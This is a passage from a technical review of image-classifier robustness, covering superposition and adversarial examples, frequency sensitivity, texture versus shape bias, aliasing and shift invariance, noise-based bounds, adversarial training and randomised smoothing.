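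Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare this formula with the perturbations found by a standard attack program. Cosine similarity is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

| Classes | Dimensions | Similarity of the attack to the formula | Similarity of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
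| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The close match does not by itself show that superposition is the cause. The formula applies to any such linear network, with or without overlapping classes, and a gradient-based attack should find roughly the same direction. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone does not identify the source of the vulnerability.

Experiments that varied compression, the number of classes per dimension, are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's label without also changing the correct label. The next table shows accuracy under attack as compression increases.

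| Dimensions | Accuracy with 1 class per dimension (%) | With 2 (%) | With 3 (%) | With 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Accuracy falls steeply in both rows. Some of this fall may not be due to superposition, because adding classes also adds wrong classes that can score higher than the correct one. Still, no attacks succeeded at right angles, and together these results are good evidence that superposition alone can make a network vulnerable.

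#### Transfer between networks

The theory also offers a reason why a perturbation computed for one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together does not change their overlaps, so the best attack stays the same. Two separately trained networks should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations if their features are arranged in the same way relative to one another.

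Stevinson and colleagues tested this by controlling which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. When all inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When every class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements became almost identical and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

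Some features regularly occur together in photographs, so networks trained on photographs might learn similar overlaps between features. This could help explain why the Gabor patterns that worked best on VGG-19 also worked well on two other networks, although nobody has compared the overlaps in the three networks.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The features of a trained image classifier are mostly unknown, which makes superposition hard to measure. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few directions at a time from a much longer list. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet classifiers that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations from a fixed number of directions, which Gorton and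 Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

It is unclear which classifier the paper examined. The paper calls it ResNet18 but lists 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for its four stages, which are the widths of ResNet-50. ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. The mistake probably does not affect the comparison between more and less robust versions of the same network, but it does affect any estimate of how many features share each channel.

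The same autoencoders also showed how many directions were active on clean and attacked images:

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

Interference could produce the large increase in the last stage, since many small changes could lift many features above their thresholds. The increase might instead arise because an autoencoder trained on clean images represents attacked ones poorly. Stevinson and colleagues tested a CLIP vision transformer by replacing the activations of an early or middle layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and 98 to 99 per cent of the attacks still succeeded. The autoencoder's directions therefore captured most of what made the attacks work, which makes poor representation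 less likely to be the whole explanation. But neither the increase nor this test establishes that the additional features became active through overlaps.

#### Conflicting measures of superposition

Better reconstruction is also an uncertain sign of less superposition. Activations that vary along fewer dimensions are easier to rebuild, even if the features within those dimensions overlap heavily. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure. They calculate each direction's share p of the autoencoder's total activation and convert these shares into an effective number of features:

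F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares count as 4 features. If one has 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, the four count as 1.8 features. Dividing this count, F, by the number of channels gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training does not always lower this number, as it should if superposition were the general cause of vulnerability. In small networks that sorted pictures of digits or clothes, the number fell by up to 60 per cent when there were ten classes but rose to as much as double when there were only two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced it by up to half in the early layers but raised it as much as fourfold in the late ones. The increase in the late layers disappeared in a version with a quarter of the channels. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has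 spare capacity and removes some when it does not.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Bereska and colleagues would expect fewer features on a harder task, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. More features also force directions to overlap only once the features outnumber the channels. Even so, the results from Bereska and colleagues count against Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, because a more robust network can have many more features in its late layers. Both measures depend on how well an autoencoder finds the real features. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

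#### Class overlaps in the final layer

Stevinson and colleagues studied the directions of the classes, which they could read from the final layer's weights without using autoencoders. Most of their tests used vision transformers, with a narrow layer inserted before the logits to force the classes to overlap. In one example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The overlaps predicted these changes in other logits well when ten classes shared two dimensions, with a correlation of 0.89, but poorly when each class had its own dimension (0.16).

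The same test on the convolutional ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with the correlation on CIFAR-10 falling from 0.80 with two dimensions to 0.33 with ten. The effect can also appear without a narrow layer. In an unmodified transformer, a stronger penalty on large weights during training confined the activations to fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Some of these overlaps reflect real similarity. The directions for cats and dogs, for instance, lie closer together than those for less similar classes. If fur raises the logits of both, the activation is not spurious, because the fur is in the picture.

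In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues measured the transformers' accuracy on ordinary degradations, using CIFAR-10-C (the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C), and under attacks that changed pixel values by at most 2 out of 255. The table also gives the average size of the overlap between classes that they reported for the same designs.

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on degraded images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
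|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on degraded images follows clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack is low throughout. They conclude that a general lack of capacity cannot explain the vulnerability. But the table also fits poorly with their own theory. Reducing the average overlap to a fifth raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, and the network kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy (15 per cent instead of 20). Overlap between classes in the final layer therefore cannot be the main reason these transformers fail under attack. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, since an attack will exploit whichever weakness requires the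 smallest change.

Under ordinary degradations, the transformers kept between 85 and 87 per cent of their clean accuracy in all four rows, so more overlap between classes did not make them noticeably more sensitive to noise, blur or weather. Interference between features in earlier layers might still increase sensitivity, particularly in convolutional networks, but measuring that interference would require identifying the features first.

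## Fine detail, texture and sampling

Noise and blur mainly disturb an image's fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter its broad areas of light and dark. Researchers have therefore studied which scales of detail a network depends on. Most of their tests use ordinary degradations, fixed wave patterns or small shifts, none of which depend on the network's weights.

The spatial frequency of a wave of brightness is the number of times it repeats across the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, the slowest wave repeats once and the fastest 16 times. Representing fur, grass and sharp edges requires high frequencies, but most of a photograph's energy (the squared strength of its waves) is in the low ones.

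### The Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies disturb a network, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave at a time to test images:

x′ = x + r·v·Uᵢⱼ

Here Uᵢⱼ is a wave with horizontal frequency i, vertical frequency j and an L2 norm of 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier heat map plots the network's error rate for every pair of frequencies, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

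For CIFAR-10, the waves had a norm of 4, so a pixel value typically changed by 4/√(32 × 32) = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, the norm was 15.7 and the typical change was 0.07. Ordinarily trained networks had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Some of these waves reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 30 per cent, and some with a norm of 24 reduced it to below 10 per cent, although the objects remained recognisable.

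Heat maps require many predictions. The one for ImageNet covers 63 × 63 frequencies, or almost 2,000 different waves, each tested on 50,000 photographs. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) presents a faster method. It calculates how fast the loss changes with each pixel value and applies a Fourier transform to the result, which gives the rate of change for every wave at once. On average over 1,000 images, ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, but the exact profile depended on the training images, the training method and the architecture. These rates describe very small changes, so they do not show whether a wave of a given strength changes the label.

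Fine detail is fragile but informative. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies filtered out. The networks were more than 50 per cent accurate, although people could hardly see the remaining detail unless it was amplified. When the high frequencies were removed instead, accuracy exceeded 30 per cent on images that looked like blobs of colour. These networks had learned from filtered images, so their accuracy shows how much information each frequency band contains, not how much of it an ordinary network uses. But ordinary training rewards any cue that predicts the label on clean photographs, including one that a little noise would destroy.

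### The trade-off in training on noise

If sensitivity to high frequencies causes errors on noisy images, training on noise should help by teaching the network to rely on lower frequencies. The network might then do worse when a degradation alters those lower frequencies. The next table shows both effects in the accuracy of four versions of the same network on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities. The last version filters out high frequencies at the input.

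| Degradation | Ordinary training (%) | Training on Gaussian noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Low-pass filter at the input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 83.1 | 68.8 | 60.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
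| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 25 percentage points under shot noise and lowered it by 25 points under low contrast. A version of the network with a filter that forces it to use low frequencies showed the same pattern of gains and losses, which is good evidence that a shift towards low frequencies causes the trade-off.

The loss of accuracy varies between networks. Ford and colleagues, whose results Yin and colleagues cite, found that adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent on images with the most severe reduction in contrast. In the table, adversarial training lowers accuracy on reduced-contrast images by only about 5 points, but that figure is an average over all severities.

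A high-pass filter at the input had a partly opposite effect. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.2 to 64.6 per cent under fog and from 44.5 to 49.1 per cent under low contrast, but lowered it from 44.9 to 39.8 per cent under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under all three degradations, but the drops were smallest under fog and low contrast.

### Noise with the spectrum of fog

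By the same reasoning, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with random noise in which each wave had the typical strength that it has in the benchmark's fog. The noise and the fog therefore had the same average spectrum. Training on this noise made the network worse at classifying foggy images at every severity:

| Severity of fog | Ordinary training (%) | Training on fog-like noise (%) |
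|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Robustness to separate waves therefore does not guarantee robustness to a degradation made up of them.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs contain most of their information at low frequencies. A network that ignored low frequencies would lose much of the information needed to recognise an object.

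Another possible reason is that a spectrum leaves out how a change relates to the image. Halving the contrast, for example, changes every pixel value by

x′ − x = −0.5 (x − average brightness)

Halving an image's contrast is equivalent to adding a faint negative of the image, which weakens every wave in it by half. Adding random noise with the same spectrum as the negative strengthens some waves and weakens others. A network trained on such noise would learn to ignore random patches of light and dark, but would not be trained on images that are faint all over. This training may not prepare it for fog either, since fog also reduces contrast.

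Frequency is thus a fairly good guide to the effects of noise, blur and pixelation, but a poor guide to fog.

### Texture against shape

Much of an image's fine detail is texture, such as fur, bark or woven cloth. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely more on texture than on shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to create images with conflicting shape and texture. One shows the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant".

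Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 such images into 16 categories. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

It was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

Convolutional networks can classify many ImageNet photographs from local detail alone. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0 per cent of photographs, compared with 92.9 per cent for the normal version.

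Geirhos and colleagues argue that reliance on texture explains why networks are fragile. Noise, rain and snow easily distort local texture but leave an object's shape relatively stable. To test this, they repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81 per cent when it trained on these images alone. Training on both the repainted and the original photographs lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3 and reduced errors for 13 of the 15 degradation types, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.6 per cent.

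The lower mCE does not prove that shape bias was responsible, because the repainted images also gave the network a much greater variety of colours and surfaces to learn from. Mummadi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that such training may improve robustness independently of shape bias.

The network trained only on repainted images was more sensitive to blur than the ordinary one. This is a further difficulty for the argument, because blur removes fine texture before it removes the overall shape, so a network that relies on shape should cope with it well. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings contained too much high-frequency detail and that the network relied on sharp edges. If so, its use of shape also depended on fine detail.

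#### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the result. They point out that the texture in the cue-conflict images also carries colour and fragments of shape, and that it fills the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on icons showing outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

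Experimental evidence supports the objection about the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background of each cue-conflict image with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to how much of the background was restored.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs, rather than setting cues against each other. They cut the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to destroy local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 people retained.

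| | Overall shape disrupted (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) | Texture reduced (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. But the comparison is uneven. In their measurements with nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18 per cent of the shape. ResNet-50 might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and these may cause errors too.

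Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also found the original test unreliable. When networks could choose from all their classes instead of the 16 categories, they recognised the shape in 4 per cent of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. Because shape bias is a ratio, it doesn't show when both scores are low. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent.

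Kim and colleagues prepared 6,000 new images, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. They scored each cue separately by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's full list of predictions, so a correct class in second place counts for 0.5. Texture accounted for 49 per cent of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77 per cent in the original test. Networks with higher scores for both cues tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs.

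*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested image classifiers on the original images and found that the balance between shape and texture varied significantly from object to object.

The newer results weaken the claim that ordinary networks prefer texture to shape, but they do not refute the broader idea that these networks depend too much on small-scale detail, since local shape is also a small-scale cue. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, reducing texture lowered accuracy by 2 per cent in people and 20 per cent in ResNet-50. But neither re-examination shows that a network with a different balance of cues copes better with noise or fog, and Gavrikov and Keuper found in 2024 that neither bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

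### How sampling creates false patterns

A network can also distort fine detail when it shrinks its feature maps. Suppose a row of activations is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and a layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second value, starting with the first. The result is 0, 0, 0, 0. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. In both cases the stripes become a uniform area, and whether its value is 0 or 1 depends on a shift of one pixel.

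This effect is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the new grid turns into a coarser one. It can produce spurious activations, because the row of ones corresponds to a uniform area that the image does not contain. Averaging each value with its neighbour before sampling prevents this here, because every average is 0.5 and both positions give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.

The sampling theorem requires more than two samples per repetition to represent a wave reliably. At a stride of 2, each repetition must therefore span more than four of the original positions, but the stripes in the example repeat every two.

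Max pooling can produce a different output when its input shifts by one position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of a row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each successive pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one position, every pair contains a 1 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1.

### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often moving an image by one pixel changes the label a network gives it. They tested six networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, without searching for the most harmful direction. When they moved the square crop taken from each photograph, the label changed for 5 to 14 per cent of images in the versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 they compared. When they shrank each photograph,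 placed it in a black frame and moved it within the frame, the label changed for 11 to 29 per cent.

Sensitivity to image shifts grew with layer depth. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the outputs of different layers, and the classifiers for early layers changed their label less than 5 per cent of the time. Repeated subsampling explains part of the increase. In InceptionResNetV2, one step in the last feature map corresponds to 60 pixels in each direction, so only one in 3,600 possible shifts moves the image by a whole number of steps.

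Networks are usually trained on randomly placed crops, which teaches them to tolerate shifts mainly in pictures with a centred subject of typical size, because photographers tend to take such pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label for photographs that closely resembled training images, but it did so almost 30 per cent of the time for the least typical ones. Aliasing makes these errors possible, and training makes them rare only where test images resemble the training set.

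### Blurring before sampling

Zhang used the standard remedy from signal processing and blurred each map before reducing it. He split max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, and inserted a blur between them. In his example, a blur with weights of 1, 2 and 1, divided by 4, gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The two rows are closer than they were without the blur, and their averages are the same. The blur also works with stride-2 convolutions.

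The table shows the effect on ResNet-50. Flip probability is measured on the ImageNet-P frame sequences, and consistency is the share of images that receive the same label at two different positions.

| Blur weights | mCE | Flip probability (%) | Gain in consistency under shifts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 7.92 | – |
| 1, 1 | 75.2 | 7.71 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 73.7 | 7.05 | 1.7 |
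| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 73.4 | 6.90 | 2.1 |

Accuracy on clean photographs also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points, even though blurring discards information. Doubling the number of layers improved consistency by only 0.6 points. The gains were larger for noise and pixelation than for other degradations, as expected if aliasing turns fine disturbances into coarser ones. But the blur also averages out noise directly, so aliasing may not explain the whole gain. An improvement of 3 points still leaves most of the mCE unexplained.

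Blurring does not remove the sensitivity to shifts completely, because ReLU can bring it back. Take a row with a single bright pixel, as in an example from Azulay and Weiss, and blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1:

| Position of the bright pixel | Before the blur | After the blur | Every second value | After a bias of −5 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
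| One pixel to the left | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

After sampling, both rows add up to 8, so averaging the whole map would give the same result for both. But after the bias and ReLU, one row adds up to 0 and the other to 1. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks that used Zhang's strongest blur on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 per cent of the time.

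Later work adjusted the blur. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (2021) finds more high-frequency energy in deeper feature maps and therefore blurs them more strongly. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that its pooling step is the best possible anti-aliasing method for reconstructing the original map. But a ReLU after the pooling can still make the results depend on position, even if the blur is ideal.

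### Exact methods and their costs

The simplest exact solution is to never skip positions. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and shifts had no effect on its output. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, similar to that of a version with subsampling. But they considered the method impractical for larger images because keeping every feature map at full size takes too much computation.

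Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, keep the subsampling but choose which positions to retain based on the map's content. Taking every second value of a row gives two possible sets, depending on the starting position, and doing this along both dimensions of a map gives four. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the set with the largest L2 norm. For the row 0, 1, 0, 1, one set is all zeros and the other all ones, and the method keeps the ones whether the row starts with 0 or 1. Since the retained values are the same in both cases, a later ReLU also gives the same output.

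The guarantee holds when the image shifts by whole pixels, the pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, and the filters also wrap around the edges. The table compares versions of ResNet-18 under these conditions with versions under ordinary conditions, where the network pads the edges with zeros and a shift cuts off part of the image.

| Sampling method | ImageNet, wrap-around: consistency (%) | ImageNet: clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, ordinary edges: consistency (%) |
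|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 64.9 | 90.8 |
| Blur with five weights | 87.9 | 66.9 | 95.1 |
| Adaptive | 100 | 67.1 | 95.1 |
| Adaptive with the same blur | 99.98 | 67.5 | 96.3 |

At ordinary edges, the adaptive method alone was no more consistent than blurring for this network, though it was slightly better for ResNet-50. Combining it with blurring gave the best result.

Like the flip rate, consistency does not depend on whether the labels are correct. On CIFAR-10 images turned upside down, the adaptive network gave every image the same label before and after a shift, but only 44.8 per cent of its labels were correct.

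A moving camera rarely shifts a picture by a whole number of pixels. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, therefore extended the guarantee to fractions of a pixel. The main obstacle is the non-linear step. ReLU puts a sharp corner into a smooth wave, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid can represent the result without aliasing. A polynomial raises the frequency only by a fixed factor. Squaring a wave, for example, doubles its frequency:

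cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x)

Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt with degree-2 polynomials as its activation functions. At each activation, the network resamples the feature map onto a finer grid, applies the polynomial, removes the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and returns to that grid. The network's output then stays the same under any wrap-around shift of the image, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel.

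These changes complicate the design and training. Accuracy depended heavily on finding a suitable scale for the activations, and the network needed a different way of normalising them, which slightly reduced accuracy. The proof also assumes ideal interpolation between pixels. In tests with other kinds of shift, the network was more robust than ordinary ones but no longer had a guarantee. When a real camera moves, new parts of the scene enter at one edge and others disappear, so the images before and after differ in content as well as position.

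## Random noise and worst-case noise compared

Ordinary noise and adversarial perturbations can both change a network's label, so they may be one weakness or two. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue for one. Their argument starts from Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. It has four premises:

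1. Networks mislabel some noisy copies of images that they label correctly when clean.
2. The noise does not change what the picture shows, so these are real errors.
3. Close to an image, the boundary between correct and wrong labels is nearly flat.
4. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines the distance from the clean image to its nearest error. For images with thousands of pixel values, that distance is very short compared with the noise.

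If all four hold, even a small error rate under noise implies that there are adversarial perturbations about as small as those that attacks find, so the perturbations found by attacks need no separate explanation.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose a correctly labelled image lies at a distance d from a flat boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image by a random amount in every direction, with a standard deviation of σ in each. Only the movement straight towards the boundary matters, and the label becomes wrong when that movement exceeds d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error rate is then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for d gives

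d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. This holds for any number of pixel values n. The typical length of the noise, measured by the L2 norm, is σ√n and does depend on n:

| Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
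| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

Random noise gets longer as the number of dimensions n grows because it combines small movements in all n directions. Only one of these directions leads towards the decision boundary, and the movement along it stays the same size. Nearly all of a random change therefore runs parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that crosses it. For the same reason, aligned changes to features in superposition have a larger effect than random ones.

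The formula also implies that better accuracy under noise gives little protection against attacks. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error only doubles, from 0.23 to 0.48.

### How closely real networks fit

The boundary of a real network is not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the third premise. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1 per cent of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image in many small steps, each chosen to raise the loss. If the boundaries were flat, a plot of the distance to the nearest error against the noise level would be a straight line with a slope of 2.33.

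Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks lay close to this line, whether the networks were trained on clean or noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than the line predicts. Each point in the plot was the median of 50 images, so the fit describes typical images better than individual ones.

For an individual image, an error that turns up in random noise is not always a good guide to the nearest error, as a photograph of a panda shows. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur.

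### The isoperimetric bound

A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. Let E be the set of all inputs that the network mislabels, μ the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in E, and ε* the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E. If μ is less than one half, then

ε* ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

In words, at least half of the noisy copies are as close to an error as a flat boundary with the same error rate would put them, or closer. The bound follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which for any distance ε states that

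P(distance to E ≤ ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

At the median distance, the left side is one half, so the expression inside Φ on the right cannot be above 0, which gives the bound.

The bound applies to every classifier, but it concerns noisy copies of an image, not the clean image itself. A network could mislabel only inputs more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, about 1 per cent of the noisy copies would be that far away. A typical noisy copy would be 0.16 from an error, which satisfies the bound of 0.23, yet the clean image would have no error within 5.71. The theorem alone therefore does not show that clean images have adversarial perturbations nearby, because that conclusion depends on the measured flatness of real decision boundaries.

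Ford and colleagues also compared five networks with the bound, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The measured distances were already close to the maximum the bound allows. Adversarial training increased the distances mainly by lowering the error rate under noise, as the bound requires once a network is near the maximum. Several published defences that later attacks had defeated, including the restoring network by Liao and colleagues, did not improve accuracy under Gaussian noise either. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing new defences with Gaussian noise as a quick check.

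### Adversarial training

One remedy is to search for nearby errors during training and correct them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a minimax problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and ε limits the change in any pixel value. PGD approximates the inner maximum by repeating the step

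x ← Π( x + α sign(∇ₓL) )

This moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

PGD might miss the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of a few images. The peaks were far apart but had nearly equal loss, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46 per cent accurate under attack.

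Results have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network for each test. The last column gives the average loss in clean accuracy across the networks that could be compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

| Images and limit on the perturbation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Average loss of clean accuracy (percentage points) |
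|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The best ImageNet network is a transformer, and the newest network in the comparison dates from 2024. More recent work often uses smaller networks. In 2026, for example, Gonçalves and colleagues proposed the A3 module, which raised the ensemble accuracy (a combined score for several attacks) of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

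### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Randomised smoothing does, and it uses random noise to provide it. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a network labels many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If the network gives the leading label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

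R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof asks which network would lose the leading label fastest as the image moves. With two classes, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a perturbation δ, the leading label's probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

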